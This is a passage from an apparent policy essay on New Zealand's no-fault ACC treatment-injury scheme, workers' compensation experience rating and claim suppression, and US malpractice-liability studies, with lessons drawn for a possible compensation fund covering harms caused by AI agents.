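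The new law took effect on July 1, 2005. ACC no longer had to find error or report each finding to the Medical Council. Parliament also repealed ACC's duty to notify practitioners of claims about their treatment and the practitioners' right to have ACC's decisions reviewed, according to the Ombudsman's *Complaint about Accident Compensation Corporation not notifying health practitioners*. These changes made claims less threatening to practitioners but also meant that a surgeon might never hear of an infection if another doctor had treated it and helped with the claim.

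Doctors responded by helping more patients to claim. ACC's *Data on treatment injury claims* (2025) gives the results for each year since the reform:

| Year to June | Claims decided | Claims accepted | Share accepted | Payments (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3,601 | 2,047 | 57% | 5 million |
| 2009 | 8,647 | 5,266 | 61% | 48 million |
| 2012 | 8,599 | 5,406 | 63% | 59 million |
| 2017 | 16,022 | 9,982 | 62% | 139 million |
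| 2021 | 14,731 | 10,417 | 71% | 232 million |
| 2025 | 23,838 | 17,768 | 75% | 412 million |

The number of accepted claims more than doubled in the first three years. ACC also accepted a larger share of claims. Bismark and Paterson put the historical share at about 40%, and it rose to 57% in the first year and 75% in 2025. Payments rose much faster than claims, partly because each year's total includes continuing support for people injured in earlier years.

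The reform is seriously flawed as a natural experiment because Parliament made helping with a claim less risky for doctors and made more injuries eligible at the same time. Wider eligibility would have increased claims even if doctors had never feared the Medical Council, so it's impossible to tell from the totals how much of the increase came from doctors' new willingness to help.

Accepted claims leveled off at between 5,000 and 5,500 a year from 2009 to 2012, then more than tripled by 2025 without another reform of this kind. The direct effect of the 2005 law was probably mostly over by 2009, so most of the later growth must have other causes, such as more treatment, older patients or greater familiarity with the claims process.

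### What the number of claims can show

ACC warns that the number of claims is not a direct indicator of a hospital's safety record. In Whanganui, for example, a district with a small public hospital, ACC accepted 11 claims for infections in the year to June 2013 and 91 four years later, while the number of patients discharged rose by only about 14%. Infections may have become more common, but an eightfold increase is more likely to reflect a change in how often staff helped patients to claim.

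Differences between districts are also hard to explain by safety alone. Wairarapa, a small rural district, had 104 accepted claims for every 10,000 discharges in the year to June 2017, while Auckland had 40. Auckland's hospitals provide some of the country's most complex treatment, so one might expect more injuries there. Patients' ages and illnesses affect the figures, but ACC acknowledges elsewhere that staff and patients' familiarity with making a claim affects them too.

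Claims that led to support beyond basic medical treatment grew more slowly than claims overall between 2006 and 2017, which is some evidence that reporting improved. If care had simply become more dangerous, serious injuries should have increased along with minor ones. Most of the additional claims were instead for minor injuries, roughly as expected if doctors had started to report injuries they once ignored.

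Many injuries still never become claims. In the year to June 2017, about 0.5% of public hospital discharges led to an accepted claim. A national study of patients admitted in 1998 found that healthcare harmed the patient in 12.9% of admissions and caused permanent disability or death in about 1.9%. The figures come from different years and different ways of counting patients, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain much of it.

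Brain injuries in newborn babies show the same gap for very serious harm. A national review committee recorded 423 cases of varying severity from 2010 to 2015, or about 70 a year, and its experts judged death or serious harm potentially avoidable in 55% of them. ACC accepted an average of 11 claims a year between 2012/13 and 2016/17. Not every avoidable case meets the legal definition of a treatment injury, but relying on claims would still have greatly underestimated the problem. The committee found more cases because it looked for all of them, whether or not a family had filed a claim.

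An AI fund would have the same difficulty. A sharp rise in claims might mean that agents had become more dangerous, that people were using them more, or that victims had learned how to apply. The administrator would need to know how many tasks agents performed and check a sample of them for unreported harms.

### Complaints, warnings and incident reports

Patients who can't sue still need a way to hold doctors to account, and a 1988 government report found the existing arrangements inadequate. In 1994, Parliament created a complaints system led by a Health and Disability Commissioner. The commissioner promotes patients' rights, tries to help health services learn from complaints, and decides which serious cases may go to disciplinary proceedings. Patients can complain even if they weren't injured, and those who claim compensation can also make a complaint.

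Doctors come to the Medical Council's attention more through complaints than through claims. The council received 272 complaints and notifications in 2022/23, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Appendix 3*. Of these, 93 came from the commissioner, 62 from members of the public, 38 from colleagues and 21 from other health professionals. ACC was not among these four main sources. The council referred 39 cases to a professional conduct committee and five to the disciplinary tribunal.

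Few doctors face formal punishment, but most find a complaint stressful whatever the outcome. Insurance can pay a doctor's legal costs but can't prevent shame or worry. So although the 2005 reform made it much safer for doctors to help with a claim, they still have some reason to hide a mistake from a patient who might complain.

ACC has a separate duty to warn the authorities when it believes something poses a risk of harm to the public. After deciding each medical injury claim, staff check it for such a risk, even if they refused it. ACC can therefore learn more from an unsuccessful claim than the US program for Covid-19 vaccines does.

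The warnings go to the Director-General of Health, with a copy to the Health Quality and Safety Commission, a public body that promotes safer care. ACC can also notify a professional regulator if it suspects that a practitioner is incompetent. ACC reported the following numbers of warnings in the two most severe categories:

| Year to June | Claims decided | Warnings | Warnings as a share of claims |
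|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10,067 | 369 | 3.7% |
| 2014 | 10,397 | 283 | 2.7% |
| 2015 | 12,624 | 358 | 2.8% |
| 2016 | 13,867 | 588 | 4.2% |
| 2017 | 16,019 | 469 | 2.9% |

Claims rose every year, while the number of warnings fluctuated. That number depends on how ACC's staff judge the severity of an event and its chance of happening again, so it could change because their judgments changed rather than because safety did. ACC (2020) said in a reply to an information request that it does not investigate cases after notifying the authorities.

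The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, examined a case that shows both the value and the danger of these warnings. ACC had received several claims about one practitioner, known as Dr X, and raised concerns with Dr X's regulator in 2017. Some of the information it sent was wrong. Dr X objected that ACC had accepted the claims and contacted the regulator without asking for Dr X's side.

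The Ombudsman found that ACC had not acted unreasonably. Accepting a claim compensates the patient but doesn't by itself affect the practitioner's rights, and a regulator must hear from the practitioner when it reviews their competence. A body that collects claims from many patients can notice a pattern that no single patient could see. But it only has to believe there is a risk before it sends a warning, so someone else must check the facts.

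Hospitals also report incidents directly. Under the national policy that ACC described in 2018, they had to rate the severity of every reported incident, send the two most severe kinds to the Health Quality and Safety Commission, and formally review what had gone wrong. A new policy, *Healing, Learning and Improving from Harm*, took effect in July 2023, according to the review *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, which also describes a wider emphasis in New Zealand on managing risk across the whole system and treating patients and their families as partners.

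These reports depend on staff recognizing an incident and writing it down. *Medication-related patient harm in New Zealand hospitals* notes that voluntary incident reporting misses most harm, and that nurses make most of the reports. Doctors in New Zealand face little risk of negligence suits, so fear of being sued can't be the main reason they report so little. They may be too busy, embarrassed, or doubtful that anyone will act on a report. A bar on suing would not remove similar obstacles at an AI company.

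### Are patients safer?

The best national evidence on safety comes from before the 2005 reform. *Adverse events in New Zealand public hospitals I* (Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues, 2002) examined the records of 6,579 patients admitted to 13 hospitals in 1998. Nurses first searched the records for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to hospital. Doctors then judged whether healthcare, rather than the patient's disease, had caused an unintended injury and some disability.

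They found such an event in 12.9% of admissions. Most of the injuries were minor, and about 62% caused disability for less than a month, but almost 15% led to permanent disability or death. Preliminary analysis suggested that 6.3% of admissions involved a preventable event that had happened in a hospital.

Similar studies in Australia and the United Kingdom, where injured patients could sue for negligence, found rates of 16.6% and 10.8%. New Zealand's rate falls between them. Bismark and Paterson conclude that New Zealand's hospitals are no more or less safe than those in other Western countries, but their conclusion relies on the same comparison, so it isn't independent evidence. Paterson was the Health and Disability Commissioner at the time, though he and Bismark acknowledged that the scheme had not produced substantial gains in safety.

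The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Davis and colleagues found only moderate agreement about which cases counted when an expert rechecked some of the doctors' decisions. US and Australian studies had also reported significantly different rates, which one analysis attributed mainly to the US researchers studying legal claims and the Australians studying the quality of care. If a study's purpose can change its result that much, a difference of a few percentage points between countries is weak evidence of an effect.

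Fear of lawsuits might also affect the records. The researchers could count only what health professionals had written down. If New Zealand's doctors recorded mistakes more openly because patients couldn't sue them, their hospitals would look more dangerous than equally safe hospitals elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the totals whether this happened.

Critics of the scheme argue that it weakens deterrence. A legal paper summarized in the ODG archive concluded that a no-fault system can barely, if at all, reproduce the incentives of a fault-based one. The paper argued that public funding made this worse, because practitioners and patients would have stronger incentives if they paid for their own liability insurance and treatment. Bismark and Paterson report that New Zealand doctors paid less than US$1,000 a year for indemnity insurance, regardless of specialty, so a surgeon with a poor record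 did not face the high premiums that an American surgeon might.

Public hospitals bear some of the consequences of their mistakes. Each adverse event in the 1998 study added an average of nine days to the patient's stay, occupying a bed that the hospital needed for others. Doctors also care about their patients and their reputations. An AI developer would often have less reason to prevent harm under a similar scheme, because people like Ruth do not return to the developer for treatment.

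The scheme could still have improved safety through its claims data, but for decades ACC made little use of the data in this way. The 2005 law did not require anyone to learn from the new claims or provide money for doing so. In 2018 ACC acknowledged that until recently it had not systematically used its information to make care safer. It first published detailed figures for public hospitals in April 2017, 43 years after the scheme began.

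ACC then committed about NZ$45 million to preventing treatment injuries between 2017 and 2021. It had a financial reason to do so, because the lifetime cost of one serious brain injury at birth could be between NZ$36 million and NZ$56 million, and ACC has to pay it whichever hospital caused the injury. ACC therefore benefits from prevention across the country, including improvements that an individual hospital might not find worth paying for. A fund for AI harm could have a similar interest in financing safety research that helps every developer.

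An evidence review that ACC commissioned found moderate support for publishing safety data. Hospitals seemed to change their behavior after publication, and death rates fell after results for certain kinds of surgery were released. The evidence was mixed on whether publication also led some doctors to avoid risky patients, which would improve their figures without making care safer.

Nobody has properly measured whether the 2005 reform made patients safer. In 2023, *Ethnic variation in hospitalisation due to treatment injury and complications of healthcare* still described the study by Davis and colleagues as the most extensive national analysis, and noted that there was little recent research on admissions caused by treatment injuries. A repeat of the 1998 study would have helped distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting. In the University of Auckland's *Medical mishaps and ACC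 reform* (2026), health law scholar Michelle Mello called for a review of the reform's effects. She considers the link between injury compensation and patient safety one of the field's hardest problems.

### Pressure to cut costs in 2025 and 2026

ACC's finances have deteriorated as claims have become more expensive. ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records a net deficit of NZ$13.8 billion in its reserves, partly because court rulings extended the scheme's coverage. Payments across all kinds of injury had more than doubled in ten years and were on course to double again in six, and the board called the performance "unacceptable".

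The government wanted a turnaround, and at the end of December 2025 the minister and ACC's board agreed on more ambitious targets for rehabilitation and costs, according to ACC's *Second Quarterly Performance Report 2025/26* (2026). ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) described better rehabilitation results and tighter control of costs, although ACC still had a deficit of NZ$62 million for the financial year to date.

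Some injured people have lost support in the meantime. ACC sent 68,147 letters suspending entitlements in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 17,310 in all of 2021, according to News Wire's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026). Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, said ACC had changed how it treats injured people without any change in the law. The letters cover all kinds of injuries, and some recipients may have recovered. But if stricter decisions discourage people from claiming, medical injury claims could fall without any improvement in care.

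ACC's medical advisers planned three half-day strikes in July and August 2026 in a dispute over what they may say in public, pay, and protection from unfair dismissal. *Employment Disputes* (2026), published by their union, the Association of Salaried Medical Specialists, accuses ACC of refusing to give them specific rights to speak publicly about patient safety, contrary to the recommendations of ACC's review of its own culture. Doctors who advise on claims are well placed to notice a dangerous pattern of injuries, but without those rights they may hesitate to speak out if ACC or the health authorities ignore it.

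## Workers' compensation and premiums that follow claims

Large employers in New Zealand, the United States and Canada pay more for workers' compensation when they injure more workers, whereas a New Zealand hospital pays no more when it injures more patients. Workers' compensation is therefore the best place to learn how an experience-rated levy affects safety and what companies do when every reported injury costs them money.

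### The bargain

Before workers' compensation, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. The employer could still avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the danger was a normal part of the job, or that the injured worker was partly to blame. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) estimate that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect only about half a year's earnings.

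Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system. Employers now pay for an injured worker's medical care and usually two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit, regardless of fault. Most buy insurance to cover this. In most states, the early laws gave the families of workers who died benefits worth roughly two to eight years' earnings. In return, workers lost the right to sue their employers, even for negligence. Leeth (2012) points out in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* that they can still sue other companies. Someone hurt by a backhoe can sue its manufacturer, and many workers sued the makers of asbestos products. A worker injured by an AI agent their employer bought might likewise be able to sue the developer.

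The new laws brought many accidents to light. According to the appendixes of Fishback and Kantor's *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000), reports of serious nonfatal accidents rose between twofold and tenfold. Ohio employers reported 795 such accidents in 1910 and 7,344 in 1912, while reported deaths rose only from 163 to 195. Ohio had also tightened its reporting rules in 1910, but that probably explains only the rise to 1,481 in 1911.

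Before workers' compensation, workers who reported an injury could expect little money and risked a reputation as troublemakers. Employers who reported accidents to the state attracted factory inspectors. In 1911 Minnesota's labor commissioner wrote to a foundry that had reported nothing for a year, "Can it be possible that no accidents have occurred" in that time? Once nearly every injury qualified for payment, workers had a good reason to report them.

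### How one injury raises the premium

An American insurer multiplies an employer's payroll by a "manual rate" based on the injuries of all employers in the same line of work. For larger employers, it then raises or lowers the premium according to their own record. Very small firms pay the manual rate alone, so their premiums work like a flat levy within each industry. Among firms that buy insurance, only the very largest have premiums that depend entirely on their own claims.

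New Zealand uses a similar method for businesses that have paid at least NZ$10,000 a year in work levies for three years in a row. According to ACC's *Experience Rating*, these businesses can get a discount of up to 50% or a surcharge of up to 100%. ACC compares each business with others in its industry, counting days of weekly compensation, claims with more than NZ$750 in medical costs, and deaths. It counts the most recent year in full, the year before at 70%, and the year before that at 40%.

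A hypothetical workshop pays a levy of $100,000 a year, and one of its machines crushes a worker's hand. If the claim adds 20% to the levy when it counts in full, then under New Zealand's weights the surcharge is $20,000 in the first year, $14,000 in the second and $8,000 in the third, a total of $42,000. The workshop would therefore have saved money by buying a $30,000 machine guard that prevented the injury.

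But suppose the employer could privately cover the worker's wages and doctor for $15,000 if the worker agrees not to file a claim. This costs less than reporting the injury and less than the guard. The surcharge gives the employer a reason to prevent the injury only if hiding it is difficult or expensive.

### Do these premiums save lives?

The best-known evidence that premiums tied to claims improve safety comes from Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*. They combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on workplace deaths to examine how the risk of death varied with the benefits available to injured workers. Higher benefits make injuries more expensive for employers whose premiums follow claims, but they might also make workers less careful. Deaths were lower where benefits were higher, which suggests that the effect on employers was stronger.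 According to Leeth's summary, a 10% increase in benefits reduced deaths by 2%. Viscusi and Moore estimated that the death rate would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

By comparison, Leeth credits the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with reducing injuries by about 4% at most. He attributes the difference to money, since workers' compensation cost employers nearly $72 billion in 2010, while OSHA proposed less than $150 million in penalties.

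The 20% figure doesn't show that workers' compensation is better than lawsuits. Every state had a scheme by 1948, so Viscusi and Moore could not observe a state without one and had to extrapolate. If a state abolished its scheme, workers would presumably regain the right to sue, and the threat of lawsuits would prevent some deaths too.

States switched from lawsuits to workers' compensation in different years, so economic historians can compare the two systems more directly. Price Fishback studied coal mining deaths in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. After allowing for differences in mining regulations, coal prices, machinery, working days and strikes, he found that the death rate was 28% higher under workers' compensation. Buffum put the increase at 19% using a slightly different sample. By contrast, James Chelius found that workers' compensation was associated with fewer deaths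 from machinery accidents, excluding motor vehicles, in 26 states between 1900 and 1940, although the effect was smaller and statistically uncertain in some of Buffum's reanalyses.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent each kind of accident more cheaply. Coal companies paid many miners by the ton, so a miner lost earnings if he stopped loading a car to prop up the roof. Once he could count on compensation, he had more reason to risk carrying on. Miners worked in scattered rooms deep underground, and a supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 miners. A factory foreman could see 60 workers in about two hours, and the factory could put guards on its blades and gears. Coal companies apparently found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors.

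The studies also cover different periods and industries. Premiums were only partly experience-rated in the early twentieth century, and Fishback and Kantor can't rule out that some of the increase in coal deaths came from better reporting.

The distinction between miners and factory workers also applies to AI. Ruth, the patient whose appointment an agent deleted, was like the factory worker because she could have done nothing to protect herself, so compensation would not have made her careless. The developer was better able to prevent the harm, like the owner of a factory machine. A user who gives an agent access to a bank account is more like the miner, because they might stop checking what it does if a fund promises to cover the losses.

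Studies that compare employers with different degrees of experience rating are more relevant to the design of a levy. Leeth cites Ruser's finding that when benefits rise, small firms with weakly rated premiums have the largest increases in injuries and the smallest falls in deaths. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence from six studies that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries. It found similar support from seven studies that stronger rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries.

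Much of this research counts claims, however, and employers can reduce claims without preventing injuries. Ontario greatly increased the degree of experience rating in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found lower claim rates after the change, but rates had already been falling. Experience rating affected only some kinds of claims, and only in some periods, so the researchers suspected that firms were managing claims and costs. Emile Tompa told Canadian HR Reporter (*Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*) that the premiums seemed to affect what employers did after an injury more than whether they prevented it.

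California's insurance rating bureau, the WCIRB, reported in 2023 that claims fell more at employers whose rating had just changed from a discount to a surcharge. These employers may have been responding to the higher premium, or the drop may have been luck, because an employer that has had an unusually bad period tends to have fewer claims in the next one even if it changes nothing.

### How employers hide injuries

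Employers sometimes respond to an injury in ways that help the worker, such as offering lighter duties during recovery. They may also try to discourage the worker from reporting the injury or claiming benefits, which researchers call "claim suppression." An employer may do this by threatening the worker, or simply by continuing to pay wages so that there is no claim.

In Ontario, the consultancy Prism Economics and Analysis examined 100 randomly chosen files in which the authorities had charged an employer with an offense between 1996 and 2012. In 48 of them, the employer had apparently tried to stop a worker from claiming, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims*. Only nine of those 48 involved open threats. Because all the employers in the sample had been charged, it can't show how common suppression is among employers in general.

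Surveys give a better idea of how common claim suppression is. The Institute for Work & Health (2021) and Prism asked 699 people in British Columbia about recent work injuries. Depending on the definition, between 3.7% and 13% had experienced claim suppression, and the researchers thought the lower estimates more likely. Of the employers that suppressed claims, 40.7% offered bonuses for an accident-free workplace, compared with 6.4% of other employers. Such a bonus also gives colleagues a reason to pressure an injured worker not to file a claim. A company that paid its engineers a bonus for a year without AI incidents could create the same problem.

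Suppression explained only a small part of the missing claims. More than half of the people who had lost at least two days of work filed no claim with the provincial board. Among those who did not apply for lost wages, about 40% didn't know they could or didn't know how, 36% thought it wasn't worth the trouble or had other pay, and only 14% mentioned pressure from employers or colleagues. Replacing experience-rated premiums with a flat levy would therefore leave most of these injuries unreported.

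American employers also keep injury records for OSHA. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined how well the government checks them. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said that employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that the employer would not have to record an injury (Safety+Health's *An 'alarming' report*). Undertreatment is worse than an inaccurate record because it can harm the patient. But premiums need not be the only cause. The records are separate from insurance claims, and employers may also want to avoid inspections or embarrassment.

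Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy* reports that OSHA was auditing the records of about 250 of roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year, and did not always require inspectors to interview workers. An auditor who reads only the employer's records will probably miss the injuries the employer left out.

### Telling prevention from concealment

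Researchers often compare deaths with minor injuries, because an employer can persuade a worker not to report a sprained wrist but can't easily hide a death. If a new premium reduces both, it has probably made work safer, but if only the minor claims fall, concealment is a likely explanation.

The comparison also helps avoid the opposite error of concluding from a rise in claims alone that work has become more dangerous. After most states raised their benefits in the 1970s, American workers reported more injuries that cost them workdays, but fewer workers died. Kniesner and Leeth showed in 1989 that better benefits can increase reported injuries even while actual injuries fall, because workers have more reason to claim.

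Deaths are an imperfect guide to other injuries, though. Machine guards in a factory may prevent deaths without reducing back strain. Most employers also have no deaths in a given year, so the method works for whole industries or states but can't identify which firms are hiding injuries.

Investigators need a second source of data to detect claim suppression at individual firms. Ontario's doctors and other clinicians filed more than 1.3 million reports of suspected work injuries between 2019 and 2023, and tens of thousands had no matching claim, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Concerns about claim suppression in Ontario*. Some of those workers may have had no valid claim or may have chosen not to file, but investigators can use the gaps to decide where to look.

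Claim files can also contain contradictions. Prism reviewed 2,707 Ontario claims, chosen because the injuries sounded serious but the workers had supposedly taken no time off. In 48 cases the worker had needed an ambulance, and in 46 the worker had been admitted to hospital. An AI regulator could look for similar contradictions by comparing a developer's incident reports with records from cloud providers and from organizations the developer's agents had contacted.

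Under-reporting is hard to measure without such checks, as New Zealand found. Before the country introduced its present system, ACC (2010) acknowledged that it could not predict how much under-reporting would follow, and outlined ways to monitor it. Ten years later, the business ministry, MBIE (2020), still lacked the evidence to say whether any reduction in claims came from fewer injuries or from workers' claims being suppressed.

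### Attempts to stop suppression

Most Canadian provinces rely on penalties. British Columbia prohibits employers from discouraging a report by any means and requires them to report an injury to the board within three days of hearing about it, according to the BC Federation of Labour's *Claim Suppression*. Ontario imposed about 4,500 administrative penalties for claims-related violations in 2010, though nobody knows how many involved suppression. Under the formula for penalties on silence, a fine has to be very large to deter employers if the authorities rarely discover hidden injuries. The Institute for Work & Health found that no province had a systematic way to find them, and most depended on workers to come forward.

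Workers will report incidents only if they feel safe doing so. After the GAO report, Senator Tom Harkin called for protecting workers who report incidents from retaliation. British Columbia's ban offers some protection, but employers there were already subject to rules against suppression at the time of the survey, and some workers still kept quiet because they feared getting into trouble. There is little evidence on how much such protections increase reporting.

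Newfoundland and Labrador uses financial incentives to get prompt medical reports of work injuries. The report often reaches the compensation board before the worker's claim does, so the employer gains little by talking the worker out of claiming. The incentives have sped up reports. Officials think they also discourage claim suppression, but that is an inference. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to pay or require someone other than the developer to report, such as an outside evaluator with access to the developer's logs.

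Insurers can also base premiums on safety practices instead of claims, so employers have no reason to hide injuries. Early insurers and state funds inspected coal mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines less. Mining companies responded with first-aid teams and more safety training. Because deaths rose anyway, Fishback and Kantor conclude that these efforts were either cosmetic or too small. An AI developer might similarly earn a discount for safety procedures that look good to an inspector but don't change what its agents do.

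Inspections seem to work better when they lead to penalties. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found strong evidence that citations and fines reduce injuries at the firms that receive them, and weaker evidence that the threat of inspection improves safety elsewhere. Leeth cites a study in which inspections with penalties reduced injuries at small workplaces by about 20% over two years. But OSHA inspects only about 1% of workplaces each year, so the national effect is small.

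The most drastic remedy is to abandon experience rating. Harry Arthurs, who reviewed the finances of Ontario's scheme, heard roughly 50 accounts of employers mistreating injured workers to avoid surcharges or obtain rebates. Only one was independently confirmed, so he could not judge how common the practice was. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, he still recommended abolishing experience rating unless the board acted aggressively against claim suppression.

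New Zealand's Woodhouse commission rejected experience rating in 1967, and a Labour-led government scrapped a version of it in 2000, according to Thomson Reuters. The present version began in April 2011. In 2021 officials considered a higher maximum surcharge and an extra adjustment for deaths, according to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2021). Charging more for deaths is sensible because employers can rarely hide them, but a single death is weak evidence of how safe a small firm is.

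In April 2026, ACC ended a separate discount for small businesses and self-employed people without claims because it had not improved safety. About 93% of the businesses in that program had been receiving the 10% discount (ACC 2024). Serious injuries are so rare in very small businesses that most owners would have received the discount whether or not they were careful. Catastrophic AI harm would be even rarer, so a levy based only on past claims would give almost every developer a discount until the first disaster. A legislature that wanted to charge for that risk would need another way to measure it.

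## What happened to care when doctors' liability was capped or removed

New Zealand's scheme and workers' compensation changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what the loss of lawsuits did by itself. American medicine offers narrower tests. Some states have capped how much injured patients can win in court, and military hospitals treat some patients who cannot sue. Virginia and Florida replaced lawsuits with a fund, but only for babies with severe brain or spinal injuries.

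### Caps on damages

A patient who wins a malpractice suit (a negligence suit over medical care) can recover medical costs, lost earnings, and "noneconomic" damages for losses such as pain and suffering. In 1975 California capped noneconomic damages at $250,000, and it left the cap unchanged for more than four decades. Other states adopted their own caps, usually when doctors were complaining about the price of malpractice insurance.

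A cap is much weaker than a bar on suing. The patient can still sue and demand the hospital's documents, but the hospital pays less if the patient wins. Fewer patients sue as a result, probably because lawyers who work for a share of the winnings turn down more cases.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that caps make care worse. It compares hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years. If preventable injuries rose more in the five states than in the other 26, the caps were a likely cause. It counts injuries using Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's measures for identifying probable mistakes, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery, from hospital billing records.

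An early version of Zabinski and Black's study found that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review on the law website Jotwell. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise noticeably. The published article makes a slightly more cautious claim, that certain nonfatal injuries became more common. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022) uses 16% for the effect of caps, and argues that raising California's cap would reduce injuries, which would offset much of the cost.

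Reported minor injuries rose but deaths did not, which is some reason to suspect that doctors who worried less about lawsuits recorded complications more openly, as may have happened with New Zealand's hospital records. Zabinski and Black think instead that hospitals and doctors made more mistakes, most of them not serious enough to kill anyone. They acknowledge that some other change in health care or regulation could be the cause.

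It is also surprising that a cap would affect doctors much. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims receives nothing, so fewer than 2% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. Insurance usually covers that payment, and premiums rarely depend on a doctor's own claims, so for most doctors malpractice insurance works much like a flat levy. Hospitals that insure themselves had more money at stake, so they may have been the ones that took less care.

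### Studies that found little effect

Most other researchers have found no clear connection between liability and the quality of care. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Some of the studies looked at more than one outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
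| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Results of births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, including safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Studies of deaths found a link less often than studies of births or of the "other" measures. The numbers are small, but they fit Zabinski and Black's view that researchers who look only at deaths miss less serious injuries.

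In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review in JAMA, Sage and Underhill (2020) accepted its conclusion but saw several ways the underlying studies could mislead. Twenty-one of the 37 studies measured liability at least partly by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. Bad care causes claims, so doctors who face many claims may well provide worse care even if the threat of lawsuits makes all doctors more careful, and the two effects can cancel out. Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law. Sage and Underhill suspect that including studies of subtle legal changes pushed the review toward finding no effect.

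A larger review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, January 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It considered more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps reduce the amount of care without generally harming patients. A hospital association, whose members benefit from caps, paid for the work, but the review also reports unfavorable results. These include Zabinski and Black's findings on nonfatal injuries and a 2012 study by Cotet that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after states adopted caps.

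Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study can find "no effect" because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. This problem is common in research on state laws, because there are few states to compare and they often pass several reforms together. Many such studies together make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out an increase in minor injuries of the size that Zabinski and Black first reported.

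Some changes in liability seem to have improved care, and the two clearest examples did not depend on larger damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no decline in quality after caps, but some evidence that quality rose when states began to judge doctors against a higher clinical standard. The gains came in areas where care had been poor. The other reform limits "joint and several" liability, under which an injured patient can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, even one only slightly to blame. Most of the results that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected on births show improvement after states restricted this rule, possibly because each defendant's payment then depends more on its own conduct.

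For AI, these results suggest that a court's view of what a careful developer should test for may matter more than the damages it awards. They are also relevant to cases like Ruth's, in which several parties might share the blame.

### Military patients who could not sue

Caps make lawsuits less profitable, but active-duty US service members cannot sue the doctor or the federal government over treatment by an active-duty doctor in a hospital on a military base. Their spouses and children can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and so can retirees. Service members can also sue over treatment in a civilian hospital if the military sends them there.

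Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate what doctors do when a patient can't sue. From the records of nearly 12 million people the military insured between 2003 and 2013, they studied those who stayed in a hospital. They first compared how intensively service members were treated on bases and in civilian hospitals. Military hospitals might treat everyone less intensively, so Frakes and Gruber measured the same gap for family members and retirees, who could sue in both places. They attributed only the additional gap for service members to immunity.

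This comparison could still be misleading if the sickest service members tended to go to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at places where the military had closed a base hospital or converted it into a clinic, which forced some patients to go elsewhere. The study's online appendix lists 15 such closures. Among patients who lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the likelihood of receiving inpatient care at any military hospital by 23%. Treatment of service members in the affected areas became about 3–4% more intensive relative to that of other patients, although only some of these service members had changed hospitals.

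Using either method, Frakes and Gruber estimated that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. The largest difference was in diagnosis, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing, such as scans and heart monitoring, for these patients.

Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients had more deaths, unplanned returns to the hospital or safety incidents, but described the results as less than conclusive. Serious problems were rare among all the patients they studied. According to the appendix, 0.47% died within 90 days and 1.54% had a safety incident. If immunity had raised safety incidents by 10–15%, as caps supposedly did, there would have been only about two more per 1,000 patients.

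Service members are also healthier than most people, so a missed test may do them less harm. Military doctors are more likely than civilian doctors to earn a salary. A doctor who earns a fee for each test has another reason to order it, so he or she might cut back less when the threat of lawsuits disappears.

Frakes and Gruber later studied births in the same hospitals and found that immunity increased cesarean sections, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies. Fear of lawsuits apparently leads doctors to provide more treatment in some situations and less in others.

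In December 2019, Congress allowed service members to claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice in military hospitals. They must show negligence, and they still cannot take these claims to court. Frakes and Gruber's data end in 2013, so their results cover a period when service members could neither sue nor file these claims.

### Funds for severe birth injuries

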